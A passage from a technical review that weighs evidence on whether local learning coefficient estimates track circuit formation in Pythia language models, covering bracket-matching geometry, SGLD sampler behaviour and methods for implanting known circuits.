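This calculation is rough because a rise of 0.5 is large for a quadratic approximation and the team's sampler also adjusts its steps to the gradients. Still, the correlation could appear even if the estimate just measured curvature. That matters because Urdshals and colleagues attribute compressibility mainly to degeneracy, which they contrast with curvature.

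The PolyPythias runs would allow a better test. At step 50,000, for example, the ten 410-million-parameter models have all trained equally long. If the ones with higher LLC estimates also needed more levels, training time could not be the reason. Comparing how much each quantity changes from one checkpoint to the next would also help. Researchers could then add the total curvature and the average size of the weights as rival predictors to see whether the LLC estimate still improved the prediction.

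The existing result is good evidence for claim 1, that the estimate tracks some property of the loss surface, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It gives claim 2 moderate support, because resistance to compression is a reasonable meaning of "complexity", and random errors in the sampler would not have produced such orderly results. It doesn't bear on claims 3 to 5, since the team identified no mechanisms. The late part of the rise is also hard to link to new abilities. When van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract linguistic information from the models' internal activity, most scores improved rapidly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off, except in the smallest models. The LLC estimates kept rising long after that, possibly because of memorisation.

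### A practical success without a known circuit

Some readers may feel that ground truth matters less if methods based on the same kind of sampling work in practice. The best example so far is the 9-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues retrained in *Patterning in Practice*. They used SGLD to draw samples around the trained model. For each of 74,508 training comparisons between two answers, they measured how its loss covaried with the loss on benchmark questions across the samples. They then reweighted the comparisons and trained the model again.

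Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hardest benchmark questions, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where style favours the better answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the samples contained information beyond word count.

The team also tested an explanation for the largest side effect, a fall of 44 percentage points on easy questions about harmless requests that sound dangerous. They suspected 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they restored the normal weight of these comparisons and retrained, the fall shrank to 13 points. This is causal evidence linking the behaviour to training data, but it doesn't identify the circuit in between.

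Practical success can't fill that gap, because a method may work for reasons other than those its theory gives. Navigators, for example, found their way for centuries with an astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The reweighting here was so strong that 5.3% of the comparisons received negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The theory covers only small changes to the data, and Wang and colleagues describe the method's success at this strength as an empirical finding. They do not compare the method with influence functions, an older way to estimate the effects of training examples from gradients. If those worked equally well, the success would be little evidence for singular learning theory in particular. They also measured the improvement on the same benchmark questions they had used to define the target.

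So the experiment is evidence that samples drawn around a 9-billion-parameter model contain useful information about its training data. This is close to claim 1, at a larger scale than the Pythia curves. The experiment doesn't support claim 3, because it included no LLC curve and no known mechanism to compare with one.

### Circuits that keep their algorithm but change their parts

Tigges and colleagues started from the mechanisms instead, tracing circuits for four simple tasks through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the best-studied task, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go out and John gives a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". The other tasks are to choose a pronoun that matches a name, end a date range with a later year, and make a verb agree with its subject.

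At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much the task depended on each connection between components, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. For the name and date tasks, they used interventions to check that the circuits contained the kinds of heads earlier researchers found in other models.

In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. "Name-mover" heads, which find the correct name and copy it to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models became able to do the name task. Model size made little difference to the timing, though models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

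Individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which helped continue sequences such as days of the week, lost that function near the end of training, just as a different head took it on. The model's performance remained stable through these changes.

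Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three logical steps to test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, they measured the effect of disabling the expected heads as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could contribute to that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. The same algorithm also appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the larger models used.

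This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to test LLC curves on the same circuit in larger and larger models, but it also makes a bend in the curve harder to interpret. The LLC depends on the weights, so it may change when a function moves from one head to another, even if the model is still running the same algorithm. A developer who saw the bend could mistake this move for a new ability.

Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. All their models share one architecture and one training set. They suggest that models of different sizes may learn a skill at about the same time because the relevant patterns appear equally often in their training data. If so, a model family trained on different text might learn the skill at a different time.

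### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

When heads change but the algorithm persists, it is unclear what counts as "the same" mechanism in two models. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, which are listed in the table alongside the evidence from Pythia.

| Correspondence | Meaning | Evidence in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | The same types of head appear in models of many sizes |
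| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Strong, across both seeds and sizes |
| Positional | They sit in similar layers | Weak to moderate |
| Relational | They interact with the same kinds of components | The steps of the name task recur across sizes |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry, for example in the space of weights | Not tested in these studies |

Trott tested whether heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appear at the same time and in the same place across training runs, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He measured how strongly every head attended to the previous token in ordinary stories at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. At all four sizes, the strongest previous-token attention rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000, slightly earlier in the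 larger models. The heads' locations varied more. In the 14-million-parameter models, for instance, the head appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. He did not measure how much the models' predictions depended on these heads, so his results show when an attention pattern appeared, which is weaker evidence than showing when a circuit formed.

LLC curves depend on these correspondences in different ways. If a circuit forms at the same step in every seed, and its formation bends the curve, the bend should appear at that step in every seed. The circuit's position matters less for a whole-model curve, but to compute a refined LLC for the relevant head, researchers have to find that head separately in each model. Configurational correspondence is closest to what the LLC measures. If the same algorithm can have a different geometry in each model, its formation may be visible in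 one model's curve but not in another's.

### A circuit that shrinks after the skill is learned

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), gives a closer view of a circuit that changes while behaviour stays the same. The task is subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The team followed the circuit through Pythia-1B and all ten runs of Pythia-410M.

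At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right, because they always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the 410-million-parameter models was 96.9%, and that of Pythia-1B was 99.0%. By the end of training, these had fallen slightly to 91.7% and 94.8%. By the usual measures, the models had finished learning this skill less than 2% of the way through training.

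The circuit was still changing. At each checkpoint, the team ranked the neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) that respond to the subject and counted how many of the top-ranked ones they needed to control at least half of the agreement behaviour. They tested control both by ablating the neurons and by patching in activity from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The count generally fell over the first half of training and then levelled off, though not steadily. In Pythia-1B it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

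The attention heads changed as well. Early in training, Pythia-1B mainly used two heads in layer 15 to carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become more important than either, and it remained so. Many of the neurons remained in use but now sent information through the new head. In all eleven models, the three leading heads at the end of training were not the same three as at step 2,000.

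Yao and colleagues found that ablating 18 neurons and the layer-13 head in the final Pythia-1B checkpoint removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. They chose some of these neurons by hand and do not present the agreement circuit as complete, but it held up on other sentence structures and on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

If a circuit's neuron count were a good guide to its complexity, we might expect a refined LLC for this circuit to fall as the circuit shrinks. The whole-model estimate for Pythia-1B rises smoothly over the same period. The two are compatible because agreement is a tiny part of what the model does, but nobody could have inferred from the whole-model curve that this circuit was becoming simpler.

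### Where the dates and the curves overlap

Dividing token counts by 2.1 million converts them to training steps, which puts the circuit studies and the LLC curves on one timeline. Two billion tokens is about step 950, and eight billion is about step 3,800. The curves from Urdshals and colleagues begin at step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens.

| Event | Models | Steps | Do the LLC curves cover it? |
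|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token rises | 14M–410M | 512–2,000 | No |
| Agreement behaviour appears | 410M and 1B | 512–2,000 | No |
| Induction heads appear | Most, 70M–2.8B | Soon after 950 | Mostly not |
| Name-mover heads appear | Various sizes up to 2.8B | 950–3,800 | In part |
| A name-mover head stops acting as one | 160M | About 14,300 | Yes |
| Agreement shifts to a head in layer 13 | 1B | By 18,000 | Yes |
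| The agreement circuit expands again at loss spikes | Two 410M seeds | 83,000 and 123,000 | No, different runs |

The best-known mechanisms therefore form mostly before the LLC curves begin. A curve that starts at step 2,000 can't show a bend at step 1,000, and it would cover only 500 steps before an event at step 2,500, which is a very short baseline for comparison. The smoothness of these curves is therefore not evidence for or against the LLC detecting the formation of induction heads.

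Adding the earlier checkpoints would be of limited help. Most of the known circuits appear between steps 950 and 3,800, where Pythia has only three checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Three checkpoints may be enough to show that the estimate rose, but they are hardly enough to locate a boundary or separate two mechanisms that form a few hundred steps apart.

The two later events in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B are more informative, because the LLC curves for these models cover them and rise smoothly throughout. In both cases, the importance of individual heads changed greatly without an obvious change in the whole-model curve. This is some evidence against claim 4 in models larger than the list-sorting transformers, but it is limited, since "smoothly" describes how the plots look and a small kink could fall between the measured checkpoints. Other heads also took over from those that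 became less important, so any increase in one head's contribution to the LLC may have cancelled a decrease in another's. Refined LLCs for the heads involved would show whether this happened.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would need enough checkpoints. The Pythia training code and data are public, so researchers could train a new 410-million-parameter model for the first 5,000 steps and save it every 50. That would give 57 checkpoints between steps 950 and 3,800 instead of three. By a standard estimate of training compute, the run would take roughly a day on one high-end data-centre chip. Before looking at the LLC curve, the researchers would use ablation and patching to determine when several circuits formed in that same run.

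Even a clear bend near step 1,000 would be hard to interpret. Attention to the previous token, induction and grammatical agreement all develop within a short period, and the learning rate is still warming up, until about step 1,430. The loss also slopes steeply this early, which can distort the estimate. More seeds would not solve the problem, because the circuits form at nearly the same step in each seed, so anything else that depends on the step number would line up with the bend just as well.

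One solution is to change when the induction heads form. Removing most repeated sequences from the first 10,000 steps of training text, for example, should delay them. Researchers would then measure the LLC on the same ordinary text as before. If the bend came later along with the heads while the learning-rate schedule stayed the same, the case for a connection would be much stronger.

Another approach is to use events that happen at different times in different runs. The agreement circuits in the ten Pythia-410M runs are good candidates because Yao and colleagues have already traced them and the leading heads change in every run. If the timing of these changes differs enough between runs, researchers can compare each run's LLC curve with the changes in that run and in the other nine. A curve that tracks the mechanism should match the changes in its own run better. The runs also include long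 periods in which the leading heads do not change, which would help measure false alarms, although other mechanisms might be forming at the time.

In the two runs with loss spikes, the circuit suddenly needs more neurons at about the time of the spike. An LLC curve that jumped there would add nothing, since the spike is already visible in the loss. The changes of head are a harder and more useful test because they leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Van der Wal and colleagues also identified training phases and early signs of instability from simple statistics of the weights. LLC curves should have to do better than these statistics, which take much less computation.

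The measurements would be feasible. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and sampling steps, one whole-model estimate for a 410-million-parameter model should take about 25 minutes on an H200. Estimates for fifty checkpoints from each of the ten runs would then take about nine days on a single chip. Refined LLCs for the leading heads would multiply the computing time, but they would be much more likely to detect a change in one small circuit. Ji and colleagues took this more focused approach with a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B.

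## A direct test: the bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used interventions to work out how Pythia-1B matches brackets, then measured the geometry around each of its components throughout training. Their November 2026 study appears to be the first to compare mechanism and geometry in a pretrained language model.

### The task and the circuit

The model reads a string of brackets such as ( [ ] ( and predicts the next token. Any closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket, which here is round. The main test strings use four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the unclosed brackets. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one at each closing bracket. Researchers therefore know what the stack should contain at every position and can check whether the model represents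 it.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at matching brackets. When a closing bracket comes next, the model ranks the correct one first among all tokens 59.5% of the time. But 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which the rules usually allow at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To find the circuit, the team ablated each of the 144 components separately. They also restored components to an ablated model one by one until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Finally, they used attention patterns, patching and probes (simple models trained to read a quantity from the network's activity) to assign roles to 26 components.

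| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 | Encode the current token |
| 2 | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Find the type of bracket to close |
| 4 | The MLP in layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | Adjust the final prediction |

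After using one set of strings to find the 24 dimensions of the model's internal activity that encode the stack, the team tested this account on 384 other strings. Removing those dimensions from the outputs of the eight stage 2 components lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random dimensions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses a stack, and the team obtained it without measuring any geometry.

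The account is incomplete, though. When the team restricted 24 components to the dimensions whose roles they had identified, the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket, so the rest depends on something they have not explained. The list of 26 also fits the finished model better than earlier checkpoints. On strings with two bracket types, for example, a different one of three layer 7 heads mattered most at step 1,000, at step 3,000 and at the end of training. Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in other Pythia circuits.

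Pythia-1B also learned to match brackets gradually, so the circuit didn't form at a single point in training. The study can therefore show whether a component's geometry and its importance to the task change at the same times, but not whether a bend in a curve marks the formation of a mechanism.

### Four ways to measure a component's geometry

The team changed the weights of one component at a time and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

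K = Σ p log(p/p′)

where p is the original model's probability for a token, p′ is the altered model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. K is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Every checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum of K, even in the middle of training.

They expressed each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix at the end of training. A random displacement of size r = 0.1, for instance, moves each weight by about 10% of that typical size. Averaged over random directions, K rises by approximately

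r²A + r⁴B

The first coefficient, A, is the Fisher trace. It equals ½ Σ μ, half the sum of the curvatures μ in all directions. The second, B, is the quartic coefficient, which is positive if the surface rises faster than a parabola and negative if it flattens off. Halving r divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so the team could isolate B by comparing two displacements:

B ≈ [K(r) − 4K(r/2)] / (¾r⁴)

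The third measure is a count of constrained directions. It uses the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, which in this notation is

½ Σ Rμ/(1 + Rμ)

where R plays the role of nβ/γ. At R = 1,000,000, any direction with a curvature well above a millionth contributes almost ½, however steep it is. Of the four measures, this is the closest to the true LLC.

For the fourth measure, the team multiplied a component's whole output by 1 + g. For small g, K rises as ½Gg², where G is the gain Fisher. Setting g = −1 ablates the component, so the gain Fisher measures the curvature of K at the start of a path that ends in ablation.

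In the earlier example, where the output is sθ and θ is trained to 1, the component matters 100 times as much if s grows from 1 to 10, but the count does not change.

| Measure | What it describes | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace, A | Half the total curvature in all directions | 0.5 | 50 |
| Count | Half the number of constrained directions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain Fisher, G | Curvature in the direction that scales the output | 1 | 100 |
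| Quartic coefficient, B | Departure from a parabola | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation | K when the output is zero | 0.5 | 50 |

The team took these measurements for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. They defined a safe region in which K stays below 0.02, accuracy changes by no more than two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

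Inside this region, the loss surface is almost exactly quadratic. At r = 0.025, the Fisher trace alone typically predicted the average rise in K to within 0.04%. Even at R = 10,000, the quartic term typically changed the LLC estimate by only about 0.03%. These results strengthen claim 1, that the estimate tracks some property of the loss surface, by identifying that property. For a single component of Pythia-1B, an LLC estimate that stays in the safe region is almost entirely a weighted sum of Fisher curvatures.

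Claim 2, that the estimate tracks complexity, has less support. Each tenfold increase in R multiplied the estimate by about four up to R = 1,000,000, and by more after that. If a component had a definite number of constrained directions, the estimate would level off as R increased. For a head with a Fisher trace of 0.05, the estimate would be about 0.5 at R = 10 and roughly 2,000 at R = 1,000,000, and there is no reason to prefer either figure as the measure of the head's complexity. This fits Vaintrob's objection that real networks have no natural cutoff between directions that matter and directions that don't.

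### Changes from one checkpoint to the next

The main test compares each component's geometry with the effect of ablating it. The team calculated how much each quantity changed between neighbouring checkpoints, then subtracted whatever the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict. The partial rank correlation is 1 if the remaining changes in the two quantities have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

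For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. The team retested 33 components on a second set of strings and got almost the same results. On its own, this looks like good evidence that geometry follows mechanism.

The team then deliberately mismatched the measurements. They compared each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect across the whole model, and then with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. They also made both comparisons for the count and the gain Fisher.

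| Correlation of changes with | Fisher trace | Count | Gain Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own ablation effect | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| The model-wide median | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A random other component's effect | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Own effect, 26 circuit components | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Own effect, 118 other components | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the model-wide trend as closely as it follows the component's own importance. The trace does contain some information specific to the component, since the correct pairing gives 0.51 and a random one gives 0.26. But a change in one attention head's trace is mainly evidence that the whole model is changing.

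Another experiment helps to explain this. The team built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints, taking a component's own weights from one checkpoint and the weights before or after it from the other. A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its Fisher trace, the layers before it for 35%, and the rest of the model for 44%. Late in training the traces rose, even though the changes to most components' own weights would have lowered them. This weakens one argument for refined LLC curves, that they show where in the network something changed, because a bend in one head's curve may come from changes several layers away.

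The count is more specific to each component, but its changes track ablation effects mainly outside the circuit. The correlation is 0.47 across the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 across the 26 circuit components. The same contrast appears among heads alone and among MLPs alone. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, as when s increases in the example above.

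This counts against claims 3 and 4, because the measure closest to the true LLC is a poor guide to the growth of the components that carry out the known mechanism. The evidence is limited, though, because the circuit group is small and the correlations for the count also control for the Fisher trace. The 0.09 therefore means that the count adds little information beyond the trace, and the two together may still track the circuit moderately well.

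The gain Fisher does best by far, but its success is almost guaranteed. Ablation scales a component's output down to zero, and the gain Fisher measures what happens when the scaling begins. If K were exactly quadratic in g all the way to −1, the effect of ablation would be ½G, and the two would always rank components identically. The gain Fisher could still be useful, because it doesn't require researchers to choose a replacement for the component's output. But it describes only one direction out of millions, picked in advance, so its success is not evidence for the LLC. Once the team controlled for the gain Fisher, the correlation between the Fisher trace and ablation fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

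### Artificial and natural brackets

At the final checkpoint, the team also estimated each component's LLC with a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that it visits settings in the right proportions. The resulting ranking of components had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from ablation (0.80 among the 16 MLPs and 0.51 among the 128 heads). But the estimates also had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so ordinary curvature would have ranked the components just as well.

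On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. With only 144 components, 0.16 is barely distinguishable from zero. The natural sample had just 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, so noise may partly explain the drop. Shrinking each output by 1% instead of ablating it fully gave a similar correlation of 0.19, so the drastic size of a full ablation does not explain the mismatch. The team suggests that the two methods differ because an LLC estimate averages over all the ways a component's weights could change, while ablation tests only one.

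The drop matters because a developer would want to monitor abilities in natural text. The model seems to use some of the same mechanism there, since removing the stack dimensions reduced its accuracy on natural brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%. Even so, the geometry gave little indication of which components mattered.

These correlations also depend on the units used to measure changes in the weights. The team's main method moves each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they moved every weight by the same amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial brackets and 0.56 on natural ones. The true LLC is the same in any units, so the theory gives no basis for choosing which to use for the estimates. Someone who tried several and reported only the best result could make the method look much more reliable than it is.

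### What standard sampling registers

The usual practice is to run SGLD from the checkpoint and accept whatever weights it reaches, without keeping it inside the safe region. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD this way for every component, every layer and the whole model, at all 154 checkpoints. For five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints each, they measured how far the sampler had travelled. The weights had typically moved by 4.8 times their usual size.

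Their settings had an unusually weak pull towards the checkpoint, with γ at 0.1 or less, so they repeated the test with settings from the standard software library for this work, including γ = 100. The weights still moved by 3.0 or 6.9 times their usual size, depending on the step size, and no chain ended inside the safe region.

The noise in SGLD explains most of this. It adds about η to the variance of each weight per step, so after 160 steps at η = 0.00001 its standard deviation is √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in these matrices. At each step, the loss moves the weights less than 1% as far as the noise does. By the same calculation, plain SGLD with the step size and chain length that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia-6.9B would move each weight by about 0.017, which is still about the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Their preconditioning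 could change this figure considerably.

A stronger pull does not solve the problem. To hold the weights within about 5% of their usual size, γ would have to be around 700,000. The loss would then have almost no influence on the sampler, which would just draw small random displacements. Those are enough to measure the Fisher trace, but that can be done without SGLD. The team concluded that researchers should impose a safe region directly, by discarding draws that fall outside it.

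At the final checkpoint, the whole model's average loss on closing brackets was 1.38. During sampling with the team's original settings, this loss rose to 10.56. A model that gave all 50,304 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.83, so the sampler was mostly visiting networks that predicted closing brackets about as well as random guessing.

This can turn an LLC curve into an upside-down loss curve. Suppose the damaged networks always have a loss of about 10. If training lowers the checkpoint's own loss from 4 to 2, the average rise during sampling grows from 6 to 8. The LLC estimate goes up by a third but adds no information beyond the loss. Something close to this happened in Pythia-1B, where the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The match was looser later in training. On strings with four bracket types, assuming a constant damaged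 loss explained 92% of the variation in the estimates over all checkpoints, but only 49% from step 2,000 onwards.

It is not clear whether the smooth Pythia curves of Urdshals and colleagues have the same problem. They used a stronger pull and a different sampler, and they measured the loss on general text. But their estimates also imply large rises in loss during sampling, and both their estimates and the models' performance generally rise with training. An easy check would be to plot each estimate against the loss at the same checkpoint. If the points lay on a straight line with a slope of −nβ, the curve would provide no information beyond the loss itself.

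The library settings failed in a different way. The model was not at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, so even a weak gradient term trained it on the test batch. The average loss during sampling usually fell below its starting value, which makes the estimate negative. At the smaller step size, this happened in at least 21 of the 24 estimates.

For single components, SGLD estimates reflected something other than the loss. They followed the quartic coefficient (partial correlation 0.50) but not the Fisher trace or the gain Fisher, so the usual estimator does not measure only curvature. However, the quartic coefficient mostly follows a trend shared by all components, and it tends to be slightly lower when a component matters more.

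The SGLD estimates also rose as the model developed a useful internal feature, the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket. A probe could barely read this distance from layer 2 before training but could read it fairly well by the end. The partial correlation between the estimates and the probe's success was 0.46, but it was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates did not show when the feature was developing fastest. Claim 3 requires a match in timing, and a shared upward trend is not enough to support it.

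### Eight heads that can replace one another

The eight attention heads in layer 0 show how both ablation and geometry can miss a mechanism that several components share. The table's first two rows show how much the model's preference for the correct closing bracket falls when the team removes the heads, and the last two show Metropolis LLC estimates.

| Measurement | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
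|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when all eight heads are removed together | 1.38 | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Sum of the falls when each is removed alone | −0.08 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| LLC estimate for all eight together | 1.07 | 1.80 | 3.90 |
| Sum of the eight separate LLC estimates | 1.09 | 1.84 | 4.14 |

At step 32,000, the full model's preference was 3.55. Removing all eight heads eliminated most of it, but removing any one of them made almost no difference because the others could compensate. By the end of training, the effects of removing each head separately added up to most of the effect of removing all eight, so the heads had largely lost their ability to compensate for one another. Because the full model's preference was almost unchanged, at 3.54, nobody could have seen this substantial change in how the network works from the model's behaviour.

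The Fisher traces did not reveal the heads' importance as a group either. Changes in the summed trace correlated at 0.71 with the sum of the separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with the joint effect. The joint effect peaked around step 15,000, long after the summed trace reached its minimum at step 6,000.

A joint LLC estimate might do better because it moves all eight heads at once. At step 32,000, when the heads could still replace one another, the joint estimate was only 2% below the sum of the separate estimates, which could be sampling error. The gap reached 5.8% at the end of training, when most of the redundancy had gone. Ji and colleagues had predicted that the joint estimate would be lower, but on a quadratic surface it can never be higher than the sum, so we can learn little from the direction of the gap.

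The sampler's settings probably explain why the gap was so small. The team ran it at R = 10, where the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace. The trace for a group of components is the sum of their separate traces, whether or not the components can replace one another. A much larger R would make the joint estimate more likely to detect redundancy.

The ablation results also depend on what replaces the heads' outputs. In a related test on the finished model, using artificial strings, replacing the outputs of all eight heads with zero reduced the preference by 1.78, while replacing them with their average output at each position reduced it by only 0.14. On these strings, the heads mostly contribute a fixed signal that later layers rely on, and relatively little information about the particular string. In natural text, using the averages reduced the preference by 1.69, so the heads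 carry information about the context there. Anyone who uses ablation as ground truth for an LLC curve has to decide which of these effects counts as the mechanism.

The team had slightly more success with pairs of components. They measured how much a small change to one component alters the model's response to a small change in another, keeping only the part that the Fisher matrix cannot account for. They compared this with the difference between the effect of removing both components together and the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Over training, the partial correlation was about 0.15 for 43 pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The effect is small, but it appeared in three new batches of strings.

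They also give an exactly solvable example in which two components can interact with any strength while the Fisher matrix stays the same and the LLC stays at 1. Information about how components work together can therefore lie entirely in higher-order terms that don't affect the true LLC. This is another reason to reject claim 4, since a circuit could form by connecting existing components without changing the LLC.

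### One model and one artificial task

The study covers one training run of one model. Its 148 test checkpoints (the team used the other six to choose settings) show how consistent the results are within that run, but not whether they would hold in another. The new batches of strings show only that the results didn't depend on particular examples. Bracket matching is also unusually well defined, with a known algorithm and an exact correct answer at every step. The fall from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text suggests that results from such a task may not carry over even to a closely related one in the same model.

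The study also leaves the whole-model LLC curve mostly untested. The only such curve came from the SGLD runs that badly damaged the network, and all the measurements inside the safe region concern single components or small groups. A sampler confined to the safe region could produce a whole-model curve that follows mechanisms better than the component measurements did, but one small circuit would have to be distinguishable in that curve from everything else the model was learning.

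The team also did not set a rule for raising an alarm and count how often it was right, or try to predict any ability before it appeared. Correlations across 148 checkpoints can't provide the detection and false-alarm rates that a developer would need. The study therefore does not support claim 5, that the curve can warn of a dangerous capability.

Neither a reply to the study nor an independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The ten training runs of Pythia-410M would be a good place to start replicating it. If the count failed to follow the circuit components in most of those runs too, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a peculiarity of one model.

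## Implanting known circuits in larger models

Researchers can usually explain only part of a circuit that a large model learns in training, and they can't choose when it forms. If they implanted a circuit instead, they would know its algorithm, its location and when it was added, and could check whether the LLC curve changed at that point. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured the LLC of an implanted circuit. The closest is the bracket-matching study by Ji and colleagues, but Pythia-1B learned that circuit in ordinary training. The tools for implanting circuits have improved quickly, however.

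### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct method is to write a program and translate it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an instruction that works on each position separately into an MLP, and one that gathers information from other positions into an attention head. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the network's activations, so variables cannot interfere with one another.

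One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these values up to the current position. For the input x a c x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have no layer normalisation, and most of their weights are exactly zero. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress them into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed sorting program also kept almost perfect accuracy, but it stored each number's destination as a single quantity instead of a separate dimension for each possible destination. Training can therefore change how an implanted circuit works without changing its answers, so experimenters have to check the mechanism again afterwards.

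The zeros also affect LLC estimates. Suppose an unused part of a network contributes uv to an output that should be zero, so that the loss is u²v². In a compiled network, u and v are both zero. In a trained network, u might be 1 and v zero. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases, with the extra logarithmic factor in the first. But with the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, the estimate would be about 0.0003 in the compiled network and 0.083 in the trained one. An implanted circuit could therefore change the estimate because the unused parameters around it are set to zero.

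### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

Another approach is to let gradient descent find the weights while controlling what the internal parts compute. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this with interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The experimenter writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and assigns each variable to part of the network. During training, the network processes one input while an assigned part takes the value it had on another input. The network is trained to give the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.

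Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It computes two internal numbers and answers "true" if their sum is above 1. When both inputs are true, the numbers are 0.50 and 0.55, which add up to 1.05, so the network answers correctly. When only the first input is true, the first number is 0.45. Swapping this 0.45 in for the 0.50 should make no difference, since the first input is true in both cases. But the sum falls to 1.00, and the network answers "false". The network got all four ordinary inputs right but only 26 of the 32 possible swaps. One training update on a swap corrected all six errors.

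If the training loss reaches zero, the assigned parts must behave like the algorithm's variables under these swaps, but the rest of the network can still interfere. Suppose the assigned part computes 3x + 2 correctly, while one spare part adds x to the output and another subtracts it. Swapping the assigned part's value always gives the right answer, because the spare parts cancel. But if x is 1, swapping in the first spare part's value from an input where x is 2 changes the output from 5 to 6.

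Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, closed this gap with strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps the values of unassigned parts and penalises the network whenever its answer changes. They trained 86 small transformers with known circuits this way. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, such as the "x" counter, and one performs a simplified version of the John-and-Mary name task. The name model has six layers with four heads each and a width of 64, so it should have roughly 300,000 parameters, excluding embeddings. Most models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

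Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data gave the right answer. When they then tested each component separately, components outside the circuit had only small effects on the output in models trained with the strict method, whereas some still had large effects in models trained with the original method. The weights of the strictly trained models were also distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models.

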